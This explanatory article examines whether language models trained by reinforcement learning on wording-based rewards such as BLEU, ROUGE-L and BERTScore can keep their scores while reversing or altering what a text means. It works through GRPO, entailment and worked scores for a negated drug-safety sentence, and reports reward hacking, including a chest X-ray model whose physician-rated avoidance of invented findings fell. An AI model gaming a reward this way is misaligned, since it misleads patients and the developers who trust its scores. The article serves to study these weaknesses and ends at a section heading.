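# Can a language model satisfy rewards for wording while changing what its text means?

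## Rewards computed from wording, and how a model is trained on them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Once it has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In translation, summarising or medical reporting, the program sometimes computes the reward from the wording alone, for instance by counting the words an answer shares with one that a human expert wrote.

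A model might keep such a reward while changing what its text means. Suppose the expert wrote "The new drug is safe for children under five", and the model writes "The new drug is not safe for children under five". The model's sentence keeps all nine of the expert's words in the same order, but a doctor who acts on it would do the opposite of what the expert's sentence supports.

This question combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a reward permits a change of meaning, so the score barely drops when the meaning changes. The second is that training pushes the model towards such a change, which requires that the model gain something by it. The third is that researchers have observed a trained model making such a change. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, and a plausible argument for the second doesn't establish the third.

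### One training step

A surface-form reward is a training score that a program computes from the wording of a text, or from a numerical representation of it, without checking what the text asserts. The reference is the exemplary answer or translation that the program compares an output with. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

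Much recent work on such rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) puts its popularity down to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The program scores them all, subtracts the group's mean score from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

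$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For example, four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

Four answers with rewards of 0.902, 0.904, 0.906 and 0.908 have exactly the same advantages as before, so a gap of two thousandths can affect training as much as a gap of two tenths. Adding a constant to every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages either, because they depend on how the rewards compare with each other rather than on their absolute size. When all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. The variant of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum*, which rewards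 only correct answers, keeps only the groups that contain both a correct and an incorrect answer.

Two brakes keep each update small. For every token, let ρ be the probability that the updated policy gives it divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

which means that a good answer earns no further credit once its tokens have become more probable by the fraction ε, commonly 0.2. A second term penalises the policy for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. The older method, PPO, needs an additional neural network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO uses the group mean for that purpose, and this is where most of the saving comes from.

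In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer with a stray "not" scores above the group's mean, training makes the "not" more probable along with the answer's other tokens. Over many groups these accidental effects should cancel out, unless the word tends to appear in the higher-scoring answers.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, long the most common score in machine translation, looks at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes the precision pₙ: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word in the reference can match only once, so repeating "the" ten times doesn't help. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which applies these scores to machine-written peer reviews, gives the standard form, with y for the output, y* for the reference and bars for length in words:

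$$\text{BLEU} = BP\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big),\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & |y|>|y^*|\\ e^{\,1-|y^*|/|y|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weights wₙ are normally a quarter each, which makes the second factor a geometric mean of the four precisions. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of short outputs, because a model could otherwise get perfect precision by outputting two safe words. An output half as long as the reference loses about 63% of its score. The original BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, but a reward must be computed for each answer. An answer with no four-word matches would score zero, so developers use a smoothed version.

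For summaries the usual choice is ROUGE, a family of scores that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for comparing a machine's summary with human ones. The variant that matters most here is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the output's length gives a precision, dividing it by the reference's length gives a recall, and the harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

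$$\text{ROUGE-L} = F_1 = \frac{2\,|\text{LCS}(y,y^*)|}{|y|+|y^*|}$$

An example from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, illustrates the calculation. The reference is "people like foreign cars". The output "people like visiting places abroad" shares two words with it in order, so it scores 2 × 2 / (5 + 4), or 0.44. The output "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference, shares only "cars" and scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 4), or 0.25. BLEU also ranks the first output higher. According to *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, every score in the BLEU and ROUGE families reduces quality to "surface-level token matching".

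### Comparing vectors

To give a good paraphrase its due, later scores compare numerical representations of the texts. A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, called an embedding, and does so in a way that puts texts of similar content close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

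Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embedding vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some developers rescale it to run from 0 to 1 by adding one and halving the result. *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* (2026) does this in a GRPO reward for short descriptions of faults in audio recordings. Embedding similarity doesn't depend on exact words, but it reduces a whole text to one vector, so the score reflects only the differences between texts that the encoder learned to distinguish in training.

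BERTScore works token by token. The encoder gives every token a contextual vector, so that "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from "bank" in a sentence about loans. Each token of the reference then looks for its closest partner in the output, and the average of those cosines is the recall R. Matching in the other direction gives the precision P. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the cosine is a plain inner product:

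$$R=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{x\in y^*}\max_{z\in y} x^{\top}z,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{z\in y}\max_{x\in y^*} x^{\top}z,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An optional weighting counts rare words more heavily, which reduces the influence of frequent ones such as "the" and "not". Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow band, so Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest stretching it to make the scores easier to read. They compute the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and report (score − b)/(1 − b). If the stretched score is the only GRPO reward, it gives the same advantages as the raw one, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes the stretching.

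In tests of 149 translation systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. But it still measures how closely a text resembles a reference, and no step in the computation checks whether the two texts could both be true.

### Metrics learned from ratings, and checks for presence

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict the scores human raters would give. Well-known examples are BLEURT, COMET and MetricX. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe PrefBERT, a small learned metric with 150 million parameters, trained on 19,000 examples. Each example contains a reference, a generated answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The network takes the reference and the answer as one string and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises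 the squared difference between that number and the rescaled rating.

Such a learned metric is only partly a surface-form reward, since it can depend less on wording alone than any of the rewards above. If raters mark down answers that contradict the reference, the network can learn to do so too. Whether it does depends on how often the rated examples included a fluent, near-identical answer with the claim reversed. A network that has seen few such answers can predict ratings well from topic and fluency.

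The crudest reward is a presence check, which tests whether a text contains a given string. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the documentation for the company's training service, describes one that returns 1 if the output contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. Because the check considers only wording, "The trial found no evidence that the drug is safe for children under five" passes a check for "safe for children under five". Rubric rewards, in which a second language model judges whether an answer meets each item on a list, look similar but require some interpretation of the text.

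### From grading to training

BLEU and ROUGE were first used to grade finished systems. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces how they became training signals. In the mid-2010s, developers trained text generators to predict the next word of a human text but judged them on BLEU or ROUGE. Researchers wanted to remove this mismatch by training on the score itself, but a count of matching words has no gradient, so the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters doesn't work. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a number for each text the model writes. Researchers used it with overlap metrics for translation in 2016, for image captions in 2017 and for summaries in 2018.

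Radiology researchers adopted the same method. The survey *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024) describes a version that uses CIDEr, a captioning score that weights n-grams by their rarity. The model writes one report by sampling and another by choosing the most likely word at every step. Training makes the sampled report more probable if it scores higher than the other report, and less probable if it scores lower. GRPO works similarly, but compares each sampled text's score with the average score of a group of sampled texts.

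Some of these early models learned to write disfluent text that scored well, which is a case of reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the score that training optimises while doing worse at what the designers wanted the score to measure. The model doesn't need to plan this, because training strengthens whatever scores well. By this definition, a wrongly added "not" is reward hacking only if it raises the score. If the score stays the same, the "not" is an error that the reward doesn't penalise.

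Researchers responded by mixing the next-word objective back in, or by adding handmade rewards for whatever had gone wrong. According to Gehrmann, the move to metrics of semantic similarity significantly reduced reward hacking, because models stopped stringing together relevant words without fluent text around them. This improvement in fluency is little evidence that models preserved meaning, since a negated sentence is also fluent. BLEURT appeared in 2020, and by 2021 researchers had tested it as a reward.

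Reward models trained on human preferences, the kind used to train chat assistants, developed alongside this work with surprisingly little contact between the two fields. Gehrmann finds that under 10% of citations cross from one field to the other and argues that reward-model researchers have been rediscovering known pitfalls. One is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

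### Why developers choose them

Researchers use rewards computed from wording mostly because they take little computation. GRPO requires a score for every answer in every group, and counting shared words is much faster than running a large reward model, which must process each answer in full. Li and colleagues say they built a small metric to reduce latency and computation. The general reward model they compared it with has 20 times as many parameters and needed 80,000 training examples. Overlap and embedding scores also require no task-specific preference data (records of which of two answers people liked better), only references, which often already exist as radiologists' reports, published translations or film scripts. The BLEUBERI project even trained general-purpose assistants with BLEU as the reward.

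Rewards computed from wording are also convenient to use. In Microsoft's service, BLEU, METEOR and several ROUGE variants are settings in a configuration file, and a worked example averages a summary's BLEU score against a reference with an exact-match score for a label. OpenAI's *Graders* lists nearly the same metrics, with embedding cosine similarity available for evaluation but not for training. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that a customer posted under the title *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

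Microsoft and OpenAI both warn about reward hacking, but they recommend different checks. Microsoft tells users to watch for a widening gap between the reward on training data and the reward on held-out data. But the same grader scores both, so a trick that raises the two rewards equally opens no gap, even if it changes what the text means. OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, which could expose a reversed claim if the experts read closely.

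### Surface-form rewards in current use

Overlap metrics have stayed in use as rewards longest in translation. *MT3* (2025), a system that translates text inside images, trains on the average of BLEU, METEOR and chrF++. The last of these compares runs of characters as well as words. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google, combines five rewards. Only one of them, the character-based score ChrF, uses the reference translation. The others include MetricX, which here scores the output against the source text, and a language model that marks unnatural phrases. A mixture like this is much harder to satisfy with wording alone than any single overlap metric.

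Other developers rely on one score for most of the signal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, wanted to teach a four-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Tibetan is a low-resource language, one with little text to learn from. Their reward takes the cosine s between the embeddings of output and reference, sets it to zero below a threshold τ, and stretches the rest:

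$$R_{\text{sim}}=\begin{cases}0 & s\le\tau\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & s>\tau\end{cases}$$

They add to this a rule, with a weight of 1.5, that gives 1 point if the output stays in a single language. The rule is meant to prevent reward hacking, since a multilingual encoder can give a high score to text that mixes languages. When they used a combined BLEU and embedding reward without the rule, the final similarity score fell from 0.62 to 0.23, and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

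Once every answer in a group obeys the rule and clears the threshold, the constants and the stretching cancel out of the advantage, and the raw cosine alone determines which answers training reinforces. Zhang, Liu and colleagues present this as a reward for preserving meaning. They checked on a small set of sentence pairs that the encoder's scores rise with the degree of equivalence. But the encoder was trained to pull translations together and push apart the other sentences in the batch, which doesn't require any of those sentences to be near-copies with a reversed claim. Training raised similarity on the translation task from 0.56 to 0.72, which is unsurprising because similarity is so close to the reward. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, also rose, from 0.40 to 0.45.

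Role-play is a stranger case because many different lines could suit the same moment in a scene. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a model to watch a film clip and speak the next line in character. Their "semantic reward" is the BERTScore F1 between the model's line and a reference line in their dataset, which comes from either the film or another language model. Three more rewards cover the output's format, its match with the video, and how much the model's notes on the scene help a frozen copy of the model predict the reference line. They standardise each reward within the group before adding the four together, so BERTScore's narrow range doesn't limit its influence. Even if the scores in a group differ only in the third decimal place, those differences count as much as larger ones would.

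The clearest example is *DobicVLM* (2026), in which Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues trained a model to write chest X-ray reports from about 1,000 image and report pairs, with six candidate reports per image. They chose programmatic rewards because clinicians can inspect them, whereas neural reward models are opaque. The reward gives a weight of 0.30 to correct section headings, 0.30 to an anatomical checklist, and 0.05 to length. The checklist measures the share of required terms, such as "costophrenic angles" and "lung fields", that occur in the report. The remaining 0.35 is for "Semantic Faithfulness", which is the ROUGE-L score between the report's Impression section, where the diagnosis is stated, and the radiologist's.

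No part of that reward checks whether a medical claim is correct. The checklist score is the same whether a report states that the lung fields are clear or that they are full of fluid. When all six candidates have the right headings, the full list of terms and an acceptable length, only ROUGE-L separates their scores. Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge that a report can have high overlap and still contain critical diagnostic errors, and they want to replace the ROUGE-L component with one that extracts the findings.

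Their physicians' ratings of 69 cases show little gain from the reward in the quality it was named for. The share of impressions rated acceptable was 27.2%, compared with 26.3% for the model they started from. The share rated acceptable for the absence of invented findings fell from 68.8% to 65.1%, which they attribute partly to reward hacking, and the share for referral advice fell from 48.3% to 30.9%. The model had also gone through a round of ordinary supervised training, and the evaluation has no separate figures for that stage, so these changes can't be attributed to the reward alone. The ratings also don't show whether any invented finding came from a reversed sentence.

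## What it means for a text to change its meaning, or its intent

Adewuyi and colleagues named their ROUGE-L score "Semantic Faithfulness", using shared wording as a proxy for shared meaning. To tell whether a model has changed what a text means, we need a criterion that doesn't depend on wording.

### Entailment in both directions

Computational linguists usually build that criterion on entailment. One text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. "The drug cured all 40 patients" entails "The drug cured some patients", but not the reverse. Two texts mean the same thing if each entails the other.

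Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, also give a logical version. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be formulas that represent the two texts, and let B be the background knowledge that all users of the language share. The texts are paraphrases if and only if

$$(\varphi_1\wedge B)\models\varphi_2\quad\text{and}\quad(\varphi_2\wedge B)\models\varphi_1$$

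where ⊨ means that the right-hand side is true whenever the left-hand side is.

This test doesn't depend on wording. "Yoga is used to calm down body and mind" and "Yoga helps you relax, physically and mentally", a pair from *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019), entail each other but share few words. A health director's remark that "this is not a confirmed case of rabies" contains five of the six words in "A case of rabies was confirmed" but doesn't entail it.

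Whether one text entails another often depends on B, the background knowledge assumed. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "The Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if B includes the rule that a painting is its painter's work. The reverse inference also needs the fact that the Mona Lisa is a painting, since a work could be a symphony. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis concede that it can be unclear whether a piece of knowledge belongs in B. A doctor infers more from a laboratory value than a patient does, so two reports may be equivalent for the doctor but not for the patient.

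People apply a looser standard for sameness of meaning than two-way entailment. Kovatchev (2022), in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level*, reports a study with Darina Gold and Torsten Zesch in which ten crowdworkers judged each of 520 sentence pairs. The workers judged paraphrase and entailment in separate tasks so that one answer wouldn't influence the other. Of the pairs that entailed each other, 94% counted as paraphrases. But of the paraphrases, 28% showed entailment in one direction only and 8% in neither. People will therefore nearly always see the same meaning in a pair that passes the two-way test, but may also see it in one that fails. The sentences were free compositions about education, technology and language, so the percentages may differ for near-copies with a single edit.

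Differences in length cause many of the failures. A summary leaves things out on purpose, so the source entails the summary but not vice versa. Short answers have the same problem. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, gave entailment models pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was only 0.29 out of 1. They argue that two answers should count as equivalent relative to a question if they give the same fact in reply to it.

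This idea also makes sense for summaries. A summary keeps the source's meaning if readers would find the same answers in it to the questions they need answered. But somebody has to choose the questions, and a change on a point that no question covers will go undetected.

### Where the definition strains

Vague words have borderline cases. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall. Charles Sanders Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, attributed such uncertainty to speakers' unsettled habits of language rather than to ignorance. So if a model replaces "180 cm" with "tall", the entailment test may have no definite result. This matters little when a model adds "not" or increases a dose tenfold, because those changes are not borderline.

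Generics, which are generalisations that don't specify how many, are a more serious difficulty. "The drug helps patients" is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains why no word such as "all", "most" or "some" captures what generics mean. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only mature females do, but reject "ducks are female". They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, but reject "books are paperbacks", although most are. So no fixed share of patients makes "The drug helps patients" true, and two readers can accept the sentence while believing different things about the drug.

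*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much readers differ. The researchers took 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense, and with a hedge, which is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim ("might" or "the study suggests that"). The raters were 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, each run 50 times. Among other things, they rated how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

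Across all groups, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on that scale, and hedged versions scored 0.30 lower. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. Changing a generic to the past tense also lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than it lowered laypeople's.

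These differences are modest, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have reported how broad a sentence sounds instead of what they believed. Still, a model that changes "The drug reduced pain" to "The drug reduces pain" broadens the claim for many readers by altering one letter. Models may also favour the broader form. When asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result, 6% of the human participants chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. DeepSeek, like people, mostly preferred "this study suggests".

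A speaker using irony can mean the opposite of what the words say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a truck driver stuck in a blizzard who tells his dispatcher, "The weather's lovely." He means that the weather is terrible, but an entailment test that considers only his words would treat that as a contradiction. To get this right, the test has to take the situation into account. Radiology reports rarely require that, but it is often necessary for film dialogue, which Wang and colleagues used as the reference for their role-play model.

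Texts can also state the same facts but suggest different conclusions. "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married", from the encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature*, suggests that love came first. "Amanda and Beau got married and fell in love" uses exactly the same words but suggests that marriage came first. If "and" has only its logical meaning, the two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances.

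The philosopher Paul Grice called such suggestions implicatures, which are things a speaker means by saying something else. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. Every statement may be true, but the reader concludes that the student is a poor philosopher. According to Grice, people expect one another to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires, so the reader assumes that a teacher with something good to say about the student's philosophy would have said it.

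A speaker can usually cancel an implicature, but not an entailment. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all do, but one can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. Two sentences can entail each other and still differ in meaning, because some implicatures come from the grammar. "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music" has the same entailments as "Ravel was a Spaniard and wrote Spanish-style music". Since Ravel was French, the second sentence is plainly false, but the first is improper and not clearly false.

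One also cannot calculate what a text implies from its wording. The reasoning that leads from "some" to "not all" would equally support inferring "not several" from "some", but hardly anyone infers that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unsolved problem for Grice's theory. In practice, one has to ask readers what a text implies.

### What a change can alter

Speech act theory also distinguishes the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* compares asserting, conjecturing and guessing. All three can have the same content and are right or wrong depending on the facts. But someone who asserts a claim must be able to answer "How do you know?" or retract it. Someone who conjectures must be able to give some reason, and someone who guesses doesn't have to give any.

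Entailment relates the contents of sentences, so an entailment test can miss a change of force. If "possibly" is part of the content, "The drug is safe" entails "The drug is possibly safe" but not the reverse, and the two-way test detects the hedge. If "possibly" only marks a weaker commitment, both sentences have the same content and the test misses the hedge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) takes the second approach in a prompt that instructs a model to group answers by meaning and ignore hedges, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" belongs with "Paris is the capital city of France". This rule is sensible for sorting answers by the fact they give, but it would miss every change in certainty if used to test whether a text kept its meaning.

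A comparison of two texts should therefore cover what each asserts, how strongly it asserts it, and what it implies. The table makes this comparison for the main kinds of change. The original text is "The drug is safe for children" unless the table gives a different one.

| Kind of change | Example | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal negation | "The drug is not safe for children" | What the text asserts |
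| Absolute negation | "The drug is never safe for children" | What the text asserts |
| Affixal negation | "The drug is unsafe for children" | What the text asserts |
| Lexical negation | "The drug is dangerous for children" | What the text asserts |
| Swapped roles | "Drug A outperformed drug B" becomes "Drug B outperformed drug A" | What the text asserts |
| Altered number or name | "The safe dose is 5 mg" becomes "The safe dose is 50 mg" | What the text asserts |
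| Changed certainty | "The drug is possibly safe for children" | How strongly the text asserts it |
| Distant caveat | The claim stays on page 1, and page 9 adds "This does not apply to children under five" | What the whole text asserts, but not what page 1 asserts |
| Omission | "The drug cured 80 patients and killed two" becomes "The drug cured 80 patients" | Often only what the text implies |

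*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) takes four kinds of negation from the grammarians Pullum and Huddleston. Verbal negation attaches to the verb. Absolute negation uses a word such as "no", "nobody" or "never", affixal negation uses a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less", and lexical negation replaces the main predicate with an opposite. Adding "not" or "never" leaves every original word in place, but replacing "safe" with "unsafe" or "dangerous" reduces an overlap metric's count by one match.

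A negation word doesn't always reverse a claim. Truong and colleagues had a language model negate thousands of sentences. In one, the Red Cross had counted 400 dead and Mexican officials disputed the figure. The model produced "400 were not dead", which doesn't contradict the original, because the original doesn't state that 400 people died.

Truong and colleagues sort hedges into single words ("probably") and longer phrases ("it is unclear if"), simplifying a classification by the linguist Peter Crompton. Their list has 134 words and 45 phrases, but no list can catch every hedge. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no hedge word but leaves open whether the relationship is causal.

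The effect of an omission depends on what the model leaves out. If it drops "over two" from "safe for children over two", the shorter sentence makes a broader claim that the original doesn't support. If it drops a separate fact, such as the two deaths, everything left is true, but readers may infer something false. The book chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill on this kind of inference. Someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may conclude that the speaker didn't see them all, but only by assuming that the speaker knew whether those were all the children. Readers of a medical summary make a similar assumption when they take silence about deaths to mean that there were none.

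Some automatic checks accept omissions by design. *BALAR* (2026), a method for agents that work out hidden explanations, accepts an answer if entailment holds in at least one direction and there is no contradiction in either, on the grounds that a partial match often omits only minor details. A summary that left out the two deaths would also pass this test.

A caveat is a separate statement that limits or withdraws a claim made elsewhere in the text. It works like a retraction, which releases a speaker from a claim but doesn't change the fact that they made it. Someone who reads both pages knows that the claim excludes young children, but someone who stops after page 1 sees only the original claim, without that limit.

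### Three senses of intent

People also speak of a model changing a text's "intent", and the word covers three different things.

One is the reader effect, which is what the text gets its reader to believe or do. Philosophers call these effects perlocutions. A speaker can urge you to shut the door by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but can't persuade you just by saying "I persuade you", because persuasion depends on how you respond. Reader effects vary with the reader, as the ratings of generics showed, so measuring them requires actual readers.

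Another is speaker meaning, or what a person would mean by the words. On Grice's account, a speaker who means something intends an audience to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because they recognise it. Secretly leaving Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene may convince the police that Smith is guilty, but it doesn't tell them so, because the plan depends on hiding the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports objections, such as the case of a mathematics teacher who wants pupils to believe a theorem because of the proof and not because they recognise her intention. Some philosophers therefore define speaker meaning as openly showing a commitment or a state of mind.

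Generated text may have no speaker with any such intentions. A person who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" may say something true but asserts nothing, and a model's output might be similar. The workable question is what a competent writer would have meant by these words in this setting, which is much the same question readers ask when they interpret an unsigned leaflet.

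The remaining sense concerns whether the model itself has anything that amounts to a goal of keeping the score while misleading the reader. Settling this requires evidence about the model beyond the text it writes. Peters and colleagues treat the models' ratings as stable patterns of output, not as signs of beliefs or intentions.

A stray "not" in a medical answer reverses the speaker meaning. It also reverses the effect on a careful reader, though perhaps not on a hurried one. A model can add the word without any aim, so "the model changed the intent of the text" can be true of the text's speaker meaning and effect even if the model wasn't trying to do anything.

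### Changing the meaning quietly

A change of meaning is quiet if the text still scores about as high as a faithful version would, and an observer who skims the text or sees only the score doesn't notice the change. This definition doesn't depend on whether the change was deliberate.

Gibberish can also score well, but it is easier to notice than a change in meaning. *BALAR* points out that when a metric counts shared characters, a random shuffle of the correct answer's letters can get a perfect score, while a faithful paraphrase may get a low one. A developer who watches only the score will miss both problems. Reading a handful of outputs will reveal scrambled text at once, but "The drug is not safe for children" reads like any other sentence, so the developer has to compare it with the source or reference to catch the change.

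A change in meaning that goes unnoticed can still improve a text. Suppose the reference states that a drug is safe for children, but the evidence is inconclusive and later trials show that the drug is harmful. A model that writes "The drug may be safe for children" has weakened the claim and replaced a false statement with one that was true on the evidence at the time. This isn't reward hacking, because the answer became more accurate. But adding "may" makes almost any claim hard to refute. One participant in the study of generics objected that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Whether a hedge improves a text depends on the evidence for the claim, which a comparison with the reference's wording doesn't take into account.

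Counting negations and hedges is a poor way to find such changes. "There is no doubt that global warming is real", an example from Truong and colleagues, contains an absolute negator and the word "doubt", yet it strengthens the claim. "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real" also contains the claim word for word, but neither asserts nor denies it. A model that adds "there is no doubt that" to a tentative claim changes its certainty just as much as one that adds "possibly" to a firm claim, though a skimming reader may take "there is no doubt that" for mere emphasis.

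When nobody reads a disclaimer, a text's speaker meaning differs from its effect on readers. Suppose a model recommends a dose and adds, eight paragraphs later, that the recommendation doesn't apply to people with kidney disease. A competent writer of that text would have meant the restricted advice, so by the entailment test the meaning has changed. But a patient with kidney disease who stops reading at the dose will act as if the disclaimer weren't there. A stock line such as "consult your doctor" doesn't change the recommended dose even for someone who reads to the end, because it withdraws no particular claim.

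## Why negated and altered sentences score as near-copies

A reward permits a change of meaning if the change barely lowers the score. Simple arithmetic is enough to check this for overlap metrics. Embeddings and learned metrics come from neural networks, so checking them takes experiments, and researchers have run many since 2019.

### The drug sentence, scored by hand

Adding "not" to the reference "the new drug is safe for children under five" keeps its nine words in order and brings the output to ten, so

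$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\times 9}{10+9}=\frac{18}{19}\approx 0.947$$

BLEU falls further, because the extra word breaks up the runs of words around it. Nine of the output's ten single words match the reference. Of its nine two-word runs, "is not" and "not safe" don't match, which leaves seven. The word "not" also spoils three of the eight three-word runs and four of the seven four-word runs. The output is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and

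$$\text{BLEU}=\Big(\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{7}{9}\cdot\frac{5}{8}\cdot\frac{3}{7}\Big)^{1/4}\approx 0.658$$

Neither calculation depends on what the extra word means, so "very safe" and "possibly safe" get the same two scores as "not safe". A model could therefore write "not safe" instead of "very safe" without changing either score. The table gives the scores for several outputs.

| Output | Effect on the claim | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
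|---|---|---|---|
| the new drug is **not** safe for children under five | Reverses it | 0.947 | 0.658 |
| the new drug is **possibly** safe for children under five | Weakens it | 0.947 | 0.658 |
| the new drug is **very** safe for children under five | Strengthens it | 0.947 | 0.658 |
| the new drug is **unsafe** for children under five | Reverses it | 0.889 | 0.597 |
| the new drug is **harmless** for children under five | Keeps it | 0.889 | 0.597 |
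| **no** new drug is safe for children under five | Denies it of every new drug | 0.889 | 0.863 |
| the new drug is safe for children under **nine** | Raises the age limit | 0.889 | 0.863 |
| children younger than five can take this medicine without harm | Keeps it | 0.211 | 0 |

BLEU is highest for "no new drug" and "under nine" because the altered word is the first or last in the sentence, so changing it breaks only one run of each length. The faithful paraphrase in the last row shares only "children" and "five" with the reference. It has no matching two-word run, so its BLEU score is zero without smoothing and close to zero with it. In a GRPO group of just this paraphrase and the "not safe" sentence, the paraphrase would get an advantage of −1, and the "not safe" sentence would get +1 despite reversing the claim.

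Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, pointed out that adding a few negations to a summary can reverse its meaning while leaving its BLEU and ROUGE scores high. They also used 300 sentences from a human-labelled collection to test how well several scores sort sentence pairs into entailment, neutral and contradiction. The rank correlation with the labels was 0.26 for ROUGE and 0.22 for BLEU, compared with 0.74 for a neural network trained on human ratings of similarity. Word overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two sentences agree. The neural network's result is more encouraging, but few of the contradictions in that collection are near-copies like those in the table, because people wrote them as new sentences.

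### One word in a long text

A one-word change lowers the score less in a longer text. If an output copies an n-word reference and adds one word, ROUGE-L falls by 1/(2n + 1), which is 0.053 for the nine-word sentence and 0.0025 for a 200-word text. BLEU falls by about 0.34 for the nine-word sentence and 0.013 for the 200-word text, assuming no run of words occurs twice.

Models seldom copy a reference outright. In a more realistic case, a group of four 200-word answers has ROUGE-L scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 against a 200-word reference. Inserting one "not" into the best answer lowers its score to 0.449 and its advantage from 1.342 to 1.336. Training would reinforce the answer, including the "not", almost as strongly as before.

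ROUGE-L penalises the inserted "not" slightly, so it doesn't reward the model for adding the word. But the penalty is the same as for any other extra word, and ordinary differences in phrasing between the answers easily outweigh it.

### Why embeddings share the fault

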